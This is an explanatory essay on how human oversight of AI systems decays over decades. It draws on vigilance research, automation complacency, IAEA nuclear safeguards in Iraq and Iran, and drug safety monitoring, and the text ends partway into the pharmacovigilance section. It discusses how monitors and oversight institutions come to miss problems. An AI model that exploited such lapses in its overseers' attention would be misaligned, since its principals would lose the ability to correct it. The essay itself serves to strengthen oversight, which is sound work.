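# Sustaining human oversight of AI systems over decades

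## Why oversight weakens with time

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means people monitoring it with the knowledge, authority and time to correct or stop it. Those people act for a principal, the person or institution that the system acts for and that has the right to correct it, such as a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool or a company that uses an AI model for its accounts. Much of the research on oversight asks whether it works at all. A separate question is whether people will still be checking a system well after it has run for twenty years without a disaster. Psychologists and engineers have studied versions of this problem in radar, power stations and chemical plants since the 1940s, and they have found that a good safety record is itself one of the things that make people check less.

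*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is partly a response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The paper describes oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into layers that run at different speeds. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient performs real-time oversight. A designer who monitors the model's accuracy over many patients, and eventually retrains it, performs systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders that retraining after reading patients' reports is enforcing rules or contracts.

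That definition fits a single deployment, where the same people watch the same tool and gradually learn where it goes wrong. Over twenty years, the hospital will replace the tool many times (AI companies now release new models every few weeks) and the radiologists will retire. Oversight then depends less on anyone's alertness than on whether the hospital can keep producing people who can competently check systems their predecessors never saw.

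Oversight can decay in several ways, and they run on very different clocks.

| Process | What happens | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare events falls as a person's time on watch lengthens | Minutes to hours |
| Alert fatigue | People form a habit of dismissing warnings because most of them need no action | Days to months |
| Automation complacency | People check an automated system less because it has usually been right | Weeks to years |
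| Automation bias | People follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or miss what it fails to flag | Weeks to years |
| Skill decay | People lose an ability through lack of practice | Months to years |
| Institutional turnover | New staff, leaders, owners or governments replace those responsible for oversight | Years to decades |
| Cultural drift | An organisation gradually changes, without planning to, what it treats as its job or as an acceptable risk | Years to decades |

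Psychologists have measured the timing of the vigilance decrement to the minute. The other ranges are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Several of these processes usually happen at the same time.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more of the submarines' blips the longer they had been on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

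Mackworth had participants watch a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step each second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the frequency as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or at most about one step in a hundred. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

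Other laboratories found losses larger than ten per cent. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three of them. One group began by catching about 85 per cent of signals and ended near 75, while the other two began around 70 and ended slightly above 50.

The variations on the experiment are at least as useful as the main finding. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Telling participants that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone, and to expect more signals, had no effect. In another condition, participants had to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came an hour in, with a message to try harder. Shalev treats the message as a motivator. Klein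 and Feltmate treat the call as an interruption, like the rest break, and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect, whereas feedback on their performance helped. Their interpretation is more consistent with the failure of the danger briefing.

Later experiments found that, across many tasks, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it comes in the first 15, according to the National Research Council chapter. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes in working settings including hospitals, nuclear plants and air traffic control. Among lifeguards, experience reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

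Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory results do not always carry over to working life, where experienced operators can rely on procedure and a sense of the situation. The effect does not always appear in the laboratory either. When the psychologist J. A. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch at once, performance hardly declined over several hours, although it was far from perfect throughout. The decrement appears most reliably when someone watches passively, for a long time, for something rare, conditions much like those of supervising a machine that seldom fails.

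### Seeing less, or reporting less

A count of missed problems omits how often a reviewer flags harmless cases. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 actions by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), and 10 of the actions are harmful. In the morning the reviewer flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions (80 per cent) and 99 of the 990 harmless ones (10 per cent). In the afternoon, on a similar batch, the reviewer flags 5 of the 10 harmful actions (50 per cent) and 20 of the 990 harmless ones (about 2 per cent).

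Has the reviewer become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones? Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they distinguish signals from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The morning's figure is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and the afternoon's is 0 + 2.05 = 2.05. So the reviewer discriminates almost as well as before and has mostly become harder to convince. Had the hit rate fallen to 50 per cent while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10, *d′* would have dropped to 1.28, and that would be a true loss of discrimination.

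In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion for responding, while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to falling sensitivity. Researchers have argued about it since, and the criterion explanation has gained support. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the latest studies using one fine-grained method find only two robust contributors, a shift in willingness to respond and momentary lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate point out that a person who has stopped looking produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

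This dispute bears on the twenty-year question. The National Research Council chapter suggests that observers may raise their criterion because experience gives them a more rational idea of how rare signals are. If so, a reviewer who has seen nothing go wrong for years has correctly learned that problems are rare, and will reasonably want more evidence before raising the alarm. Airport baggage screeners, who look for things that are almost never there, face a similar situation. Going from hours to decades is a big extrapolation, but a rest break would not reverse a shift that had this cause.

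The same arithmetic explains alert fatigue. Of the morning's 107 flags, 99 concern harmless actions. If software had raised those flags, a person who dismissed them all unread would have been right about 13 times in 14. Adding alarms is therefore a doubtful cure for inattention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control rooms, thought that people watching for rare events needed artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned in the same passage that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse them.

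### Trusting a machine that is usually right

People develop alert fatigue when warnings are mostly wrong. Complacency and automation bias are the larger worry for AI systems that keep improving, because people become more prone to both when a system is mostly right.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed empirical studies of complacency and automation bias. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This condition is close to universal, because organisations usually automate a task so that staff can do something else. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when the aid gives no alert and the person misses the problem, and errors of commission, when the aid is wrong and the person follows it. Both complacency and automation bias affect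 experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A rule telling overseers to guard against over-reliance is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She added that the classic countermeasure, making them keep a log, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

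Sharpe and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse. With an AI tool for reading scans, the radiologist reviews the results of a search instead of doing the search, and the better the tool becomes, the less prepared the radiologist may be for its next mistake. In groups, they add, each member may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch the failure. They acknowledge that very little experimental work bears on teams of this kind, so the group risk is a reasonable worry more than a finding.

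### Automation and the skill to supervise it

Bainbridge's central argument was that an overseer can be alert and properly suspicious and still not know what to do. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by running the process, which the automatic system now does.

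Bainbridge described how operators who monitor an automated plant lose several kinds of ability. The refinements of manual skill, such as timing, go first. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since this knowledge develops through using it and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. These losses matter most when the operator has to take over, because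 something is usually already wrong by then and the task requires more skill than normal.

Retraining cannot fully solve the supervisor's problem. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator would judge them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and much current AI oversight puts people in the same position.

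The paper's argument rests on other people's studies and on knowledge of particular plants, and it includes no new experiment. Later work supports its main claim. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that successful automation can lead people to rely on the system and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity. But they note that this literature mostly concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and they leave open how far it applies to office work. Reviewing an AI model's code or legal drafting looks more like office work than like controlling a chemical reactor, so the same caution applies.

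Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practice on simulators. Pilots and reactor operators do a good deal of simulator training. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, although the spending looks least necessary there because people rarely have to intervene.

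### When the overseers change

Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of 1983, and that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The first overseers of an automated system are therefore probably the best it will have, unless someone deliberately trains their successors. As staff leave, an institution loses people who once did the work themselves and who remember why a given check exists. AI models are also replaced, and what an overseer has learned about one model's characteristic errors may be of little use with the next.

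Cultural drift can weaken oversight even if no one leaves the team or decides to lower its standards. For example, a review team might read every action the software flags in its first year. By its fifth year, it might read only a sample, because the volume has grown and nothing bad has turned up. By its fifteenth year, the team would take "review" to mean reading a sample, and if a new manager asked whether it reviewed flagged actions, it would sincerely say yes.

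Fixing one of these processes may not fix another. Gaube and colleagues list what overseers need before they can act: timely information, the ability to notice and interpret it, relevant skill, the authority and willingness to intervene, and a feasible intervention. Shorter shifts give a hospital rested reviewers, but they may still lack the skill to recognise subtle errors. Simulator training teaches that skill, but a skilled reviewer may lack the authority to switch the system off, or may hesitate to use it because downtime costs money.

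A remedy for one problem can also create another. Adding a second reviewer guards against one person's lapse, but when Gaube and colleagues worked through the example of an AI hiring system, they found that having two designated overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility. People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so a common proposal for countering the vigilance decrement is to make signals artificially more frequent. Bainbridge advised against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

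## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting the same states since the 1970s

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has inspected some countries for half a century. Its inspectors check whether governments are secretly taking uranium or plutonium from civilian use to make a bomb, which rarely happens. The agency calls its system of checks safeguards, and some proposals for AI treaties use it as a model. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974, and the inspectors of that year have long since left. Safeguards have run long enough to have experienced most of the slow kinds of decay, including one that went uncorrected until a war exposed it.

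The legal basis for nuclear safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify the promise. The agency answers to a Board of Governors from 35 member states, and the board decides what to do when a state breaks its agreement.

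### How the agency checks a state

A state first declares what nuclear material it holds, how much and where, and supplies the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors study each design, then visit to confirm that the building matches. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on the country, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*.

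After that, much of the work is bookkeeping. Each facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the state sends them to Vienna. About once a year the operator takes stock and inspectors verify the result. Any gap between the books and the stocktake is "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for* = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and then finds 540 kg in its stocktake. According to its records it should have 550 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, the scales may be slightly off, or some of it may be stuck in the pipes. Say that measurement error at this plant has a standard deviation of 5 kg, and inspectors investigate any shortfall above 8.2 kg. They will raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of honest years and catch a real theft of 10 kg about 64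 per cent of the time. In the terms of the previous section, *d′* is 2. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but raise more false alarms, each of which inspectors would have to discuss with a government in awkward circumstances.

A stocktake establishes only what was there on the day. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, an inspector can trust that the last measurement still holds without repeating it. The agency calls this unbroken record of monitored material or activity "continuity of knowledge".

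How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. The IAEA measures this material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

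Once a year, the agency combines all this into a conclusion about each state. It can conclude that the material the state declared stayed in peaceful use. It can also conclude that the state has no undeclared material or activities, which requires much wider access. For its first two decades under the NPT, the agency in practice sought only the first conclusion.

### How "all material" came to mean "declared material"

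The negotiators who drafted the model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s foresaw this problem. South Africa's delegation proposed that the agency deal only with material that a state reported. The other delegations refused, because a state that meant to cheat could leave material off its list. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the final text gave the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards covered all such material, reported or not.

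Inspectors nevertheless ended up working much as if South Africa had won. Trevor Findlay, who has written a book on the agency's culture, wrote in the University of Melbourne magazine *Pursuit* (2022) that inspectors concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct and neglected whether it was complete, and that accounting became a box-ticking exercise. When inspectors returned to Iraq after the Gulf War, they discovered that it had built a separate, parallel set of nuclear facilities close to the sites they had been inspecting, and had come much nearer to a weapon than they had suspected.

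Findlay reports that safeguards veterans, and even people who negotiated the agreements, cannot explain how this happened. His own explanation is gradual cultural drift, similar to the way NASA's managers came to accept damage to the space shuttle. No state had ever committed a major, intentional violation, so the agency took past experience as its guide. It was also busy building a worldwide inspection system for declared material, and it neither trained nor encouraged inspectors to look for signs of anything else. The agency gave Iraq no extra scrutiny despite media reports of Iraqi nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi facilities and Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it suspected a weapons programme.

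Complacency was only part of the problem. The agency's rules at the time forbade inspectors to use media reports in their assessments. Governments were reluctant to share intelligence that might reveal its sources, and they had never much liked intrusive inspections. They also assumed that a state planning to build a bomb would not join the treaty. An unusually suspicious inspector in 1988 would have had little official evidence and little encouragement to pursue it.

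This failure also differed from the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured with his clock. Inspectors could have been perfectly alert at every declared site in Iraq and still have missed the programme, because their job, as they understood it, did not include the places where the programme was. The written mandate was correct throughout, but it did not prevent the failure.

### The reforms, and a power that fell out of use

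The agency responded with Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and planned length of two years. It culminated in May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts this protocol gives the agency information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle. It also grants inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites and take environmental samples that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

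Other changes did not depend on the protocol. The agency began to use satellite images, open sources and intelligence, and to assess each state as a whole instead of adding up its facilities. It also improved the recruitment and training of inspectors and analysts. Findlay thinks the agency learned its lesson, and later events give this some support. Rockwood and colleagues note that every time the Board has reported a state to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the issue has been completeness, which the agency used to neglect.

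An obvious weakness of the reform is that the protocol is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. More than 30 per cent of states with the protocol in force had problems reporting the required information over the five years that Rockwood and colleagues examined, and some had not submitted a first declaration.

The old argument also came back in the early 2010s. When the agency tried to develop its assessments of states as a whole, some governments questioned whether it had the authority to look for undeclared material at all, although the Board had reaffirmed that authority many times. Rockwood and colleagues think that some of these governments sincerely did not know the history, while others were "wilfully unaware" and took advantage of the confusion. They recommend that training for new diplomats and new agency staff include the history of the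 dispute. Turnover affects the people who supervise the inspectors as well as the inspectors, and a new delegate in Vienna may reopen a question that others settled decades earlier.

The agency has almost never used one of its most important powers, the special inspection. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement allows one when the agency considers that the information it has from the state, including from routine inspections, is not enough to do its job. The agency does not have to show that nuclear material is present at the place it wants to see. According to a former staff member cited by Rockwood and colleagues, it formally invoked this power three times before 1991, each time for a site the state had already declared.

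In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Board reaffirmed the agency's power to conduct special inspections, but said it expected them to be rare. That year, Romania's new government requested one because it had discovered its predecessor's secret nuclear work and wanted a clean slate. In 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", and when North Korea still refused, the Board reported it to the Security Council. As of 2019, the agency had not formally used the power against an undeclared site again. Findlay writes that people came to regard special inspections as too politically sensitive to start.

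There is a reasonable defence of this restraint. The Board is politically divided, and agency staff have compared it to a jury, before which a prosecutor who brings only strong cases is more likely to win. Complementary access also serves some of the same purposes with less confrontation. But it is unavailable in states without the protocol, and special inspections can cover more, including requests for information and activities beyond sampling. Long disuse probably makes the problem worse, because a request after three decades would be an accusation, whereas requests every few years would be routine.

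### Can a yearly conclusion become a habit?

An analyst who has reached the same conclusion about a well-behaved country for twenty years has good reason to expect it again. This is the rational shift in criterion described in the previous section, and something like it seems to have affected the whole agency before 1991. Could it happen again with the broader, post-Iraq conclusions?

The agency has shown that it will withhold a conclusion. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. This is good evidence that the process is not entirely automatic. It is a weak test of the agency's attention, however, because it was obvious that Iran had shut inspectors out of its bombed facilities. A better test would be whether the agency notices a small anomaly in the accounts of a cooperative country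 that attracts little attention.

The agency has many small problems that its staff could get used to. At the end of 2017, a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements had not set up a national authority or contact point to deal with it, and the authorities in another quarter did not respond satisfactorily to its requests. Inspectors had trouble obtaining visas in 10 per cent of states, and in roughly a quarter, the number of approved inspectors was limited or zero. Rockwood and colleagues, who took these figures from the agency's annual implementation report, think that many of the states involved may simply not understand their obligations. That is plausible, but it is also what staff would come to assume after years of harmless paperwork failures, and a state with something to hide could exploit that assumption.

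Outsiders cannot easily judge how the agency weighs such problems, because the Board does not routinely release the full report. Rockwood and colleagues propose publishing it, considering whether to name the states concerned again, and including the agency's own failures, such as broken equipment. Publication would help, but it would not measure whether analysts still check carefully. The agency could measure that with a seeded test, which plants a known problem in ordinary work to see whether reviewers detect it. Managers could presumably give an analyst a file on an invented country, since planting a fake diversion in a real country's accounts would be diplomatically reckless.

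Analysts already have more satellite and surveillance images than they can comfortably examine, and machine-learning software may soon do more of the sorting. Rockwood and colleagues recommend using such tools to aid human analysts, not replace them. This is sensible but not sufficient, because an analyst who examines only the images a model has flagged is still exposed to automation bias.

### Inspectors who leave after seven years

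The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years. They start on a contract of two or three years, which the agency can extend by a year or two at a time until they reach the limit. People call this the seven-year rule, although no formal rule exists. Inspectors were long exempt in practice because they were expensive to recruit and train and because the agency valued their memory. The agency began applying the limit to inspectors only in the decade or so before 2019.

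The policy came out of employment disputes rather than a theory of good inspection. In the 1990s, several staff members whose contracts had ended appealed to the International Labour Organization. It found that after roughly seven years of regular renewals, an employee could legitimately expect another, whatever the contract said. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, formally introduced the limit in response, according to earlier work by Findlay that Rockwood and colleagues summarise.

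Rotation does have advantages. It prevents people from "retiring in place" and blocking the promotion of others. It removes weak performers without a written record of their poor performance, which by most accounts the agency's managers are unwilling to produce. Auditors also argue that people who check the same client for too long become friendly with it and stop asking uncomfortable questions.

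Strict rotation mainly weakens the agency's expertise. It takes years to learn to inspect a complicated plant or to analyse environmental samples or material balances, so the agency loses many of these specialists soon after they become fully useful. The pool of replacements with operating experience is also shrinking. Rockwood and colleagues argue that strict rotation may even harm independence from national interests. They do not explain why, but someone who will need a job at home in a few years has a reason not to annoy the government there.

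Iraq complicates the case for memory. Inspectors were exempt from the limit in the years when the agency forgot about undeclared material, so long service evidently did not protect its purpose. Experienced people can preserve bad habits too. But newcomers learn the job from whoever is already there, so faster turnover would not obviously have helped unless somebody had taught them what the agreements required. One episode cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that an institution should treat technical skill and knowledge of its mandate as separate things to preserve, since the inspectors of the 1980s had plenty of technical skill.

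Rockwood and colleagues suggest keeping rotation but exempting posts that need specialised training and long memory, and granting extensions to people who perform well. They also suggest sabbaticals or moving staff between jobs inside the agency. This seems better than rotating everyone or no one, although it depends on honest performance reviews, which managers have so far avoided.

### A growing job on a flat budget

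For decades, the safeguards budget has grown little faster than inflation, except for an increase of 10 per cent over four years that began in 2003. The workload has grown over the same decades, as more nuclear material and more facilities have come under safeguards. Closing a facility does not reduce the workload immediately, because inspectors must keep checking it until the agency confirms that the operator has decommissioned it.

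In April 2019, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said that the budget had fallen that year. He warned that if cuts continued, "a reduction in the number of IAEA inspectors will be unavoidable", and added that there were limits to what greater efficiency could achieve. A flat budget has probably forced some useful savings, and has kept the agency small. But it has also delayed new equipment and left little room for unexpected needs.

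Voluntary contributions fill some of the gap. The agency's statute requires inspections to be funded from the regular budget, so that no donor can buy influence over them, but voluntary contributions can help pay for extra monitoring. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the annual cost of applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions. Pledges covered about five more months of the work, until January 2026, although the commitments ran for years.

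### Iran: when inspectors cannot get in

On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped work and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

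By the end of February 2026, inspectors had returned to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Iran did not let them into any facility that the attacks had damaged. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped again. Since then, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) notes, so it is not the site of greatest concern.

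The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further, and the agency and Western powers believe most of it is intact. The agency aims to detect the loss of a single weapon's worth within a month, but it has now been unable to check this stock for well over a year.

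The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. The agency still does not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Most states with significant nuclear activities follow a rule that requires them to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. The rule would have covered the Isfahan plant, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

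The agency is still paying attention to Iran and knows which buildings it wants to enter, but it keeps asking and cannot get in. Early in 2026 its analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They could not tell from the images what the vehicles were doing, and on 6 February the agency wrote to request an inspection. The problem in Iraq before 1991 was different, because inspectors had access to the declared sites and did not look beyond them. Training, staffing and better images can help inspectors who are not looking far enough, but access in Iran depends on what other governments are willing to do and on what Iran will accept.

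The two sides disagree about who is to blame. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States maintain that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspections. According to the Associated Press, Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. It has also raised concerns about whether what inspectors learn will stay confidential. Those fears are understandable, since its facilities have been bombed twice. But the agency replies that a state cannot make its safeguards obligations conditional on the removal of threats, which is hard to dispute if the obligations are to mean much. The Board has itself moved slowly. In September 2026, the four governments acknowledged that it had delayed for more than a year a step that the agency's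 statute requires after a finding of non-compliance.

### What renewed access could repair

Iran had already interrupted the agency's monitoring record once. Under the 2015 deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme, the agency also monitored the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing it altogether in February 2021. For a while, Iran and the agency used a stopgap: the agency's cameras kept recording, and Iran held the data to hand over later. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes this as an attempt to preserve continuity of knowledge. It could work only if the cameras kept running and Iran eventually handed everything over. In remarks reproduced by Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, warned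 the Board that the agency's confidence in the record was declining over time.

In June 2022, Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The agency has since said it will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key components Iran made, or of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Its position on enriched uranium is less final, and in its November 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, it called for re-establishing the inventory from Iran's own reports and then verifying it.

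| What the agency wants to know | Last verified | What renewed access could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | What exists at the sites inspectors visit, but not how many Iran has made |
| Stock of enriched uranium | May 2025, with estimates to 13 June | What remains where inspectors can measure it, starting from Iran's account |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 | Its present condition, but not everything that happened there in the gap |
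| Isfahan enrichment plant | Never | Its location, design and contents |

If Iran let inspectors in tomorrow and they measured 400 kg of the most highly enriched uranium, about 41 kg would be missing, close to one weapon's worth by the same yardstick. It could be under rubble, it could have leaked away as gas when the bombs hit, or someone could have driven it out of a tunnel. The accounting equation requires a figure for everything that left the stock, and nobody independent recorded one. Inspectors could look for traces in the rubble and test whether Iran's explanation fits. They might well become fairly confident, but they would still be judging an account given by the state they are supposed to check.

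If inspectors found the entire stock of uranium in its original containers, most of the doubt about it would disappear, so renewed access is worth having, preferably soon. Access would remove much less of the doubt about the centrifuges. Inspectors can count the machines Iran shows them, but since 2021 they have had no reliable total to compare with that count, and Iran could be running other machines in a building they don't know about.

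## Drug safety monitoring: looking for harms years after approval

Drug regulators have little trouble getting access to the medicines they oversee, which are sold in pharmacies and taken by thousands or millions of people. But the evidence that a medicine harms some of those people is scattered among doctors who may each see one puzzling patient. Somebody has to collect those cases, recognise a pattern and act on it, often many years after everyone concerned has come to regard the drug as safe.

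The World Health Organization (WHO) defines drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, as detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing adverse events and other drug-related problems (quoted in Botsis, Ball and Norén, 2023, *Computational methods and systems to support decision making in pharmacovigilance*). Trials before approval are too small and too short to do all of this. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people, there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody in the trial suffers the reaction. If one person does, the case will probably look like a coincidence.

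Modern pharmacovigilance began with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It caused severe limb malformations in thousands of babies. The disaster exposed how poorly countries collected and shared reports of harm, and in 1968 the WHO set up an international programme to pool them. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), recounts this history. CIOMS is a Geneva body whose working groups bring together regulators, drug companies and academics, and it has written much of the field's guidance.

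### From a suspicion to a decision

The basic method is spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm tells the manufacturer or the national authority. They do not need to be sure, and reporting is usually voluntary. Staff at the company or authority check whether they already have the case, code the drug and the reaction in standard terms, and assess the medical details. They then send the report to larger databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) or the WHO's global collection, VigiBase.

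A signal is information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm nobody had linked to it, or a known harm more often than people thought. The information must be strong enough to justify investigation, and it may come from one striking report or from a pattern in thousands. Specialists at companies, regulators and monitoring centres first check for an obvious innocent explanation. If they don't find one, they look at other kinds of evidence, including clinical trials, patients' health records and laboratory studies of how the drug might cause the harm.

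A regulator persuaded by evidence of harm can require a further study, add a label warning (which prescribing software may then show to doctors), restrict who may take the drug, or suspend its licence. It rarely ends sales. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 22 of the 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, nearly all for safety reasons.

### Eight reports out of two hundred

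The databases contain far too many combinations of drug and reaction for anyone to read through. Since the late 1990s, organisations have used software to rank them by disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a reaction appears in reports on one drug with how often it appears in reports on all the others. Take a drug with 200 reports:

| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
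|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 8 | 200 | 0.04 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

*PRR* = (8 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4.

Of this drug's 200 reports, 8 mention the event, compared with about 2 if the drug were like the others. That is a ratio of about 4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.0 to 7.9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test. This drug would pass, so a specialist should now read the eight reports.

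The specialist cannot conclude that the drug quadruples anyone's risk, because both denominators count reports, not patients. The database does not record how many people took the drug or how many had the event without reporting it. Heart attacks will be reported for a diabetes drug partly because people with diabetes have more heart attacks. A newspaper story can also prompt a rush of reports about one drug. Some reports may be duplicates, and if four of the eight describe the same patients as the other four, the ratio falls to about 2. The specialist therefore checks when the symptoms began, what else the patient was taking, and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug.

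A low ratio can mislead too. Suppose the same drug also upsets people's stomachs, and doctors send in another 600 reports about that. The eight reports are now 1 per cent of 800, and the ratio is exactly 1. The software would show nothing unusual, although the drug is just as dangerous as before.

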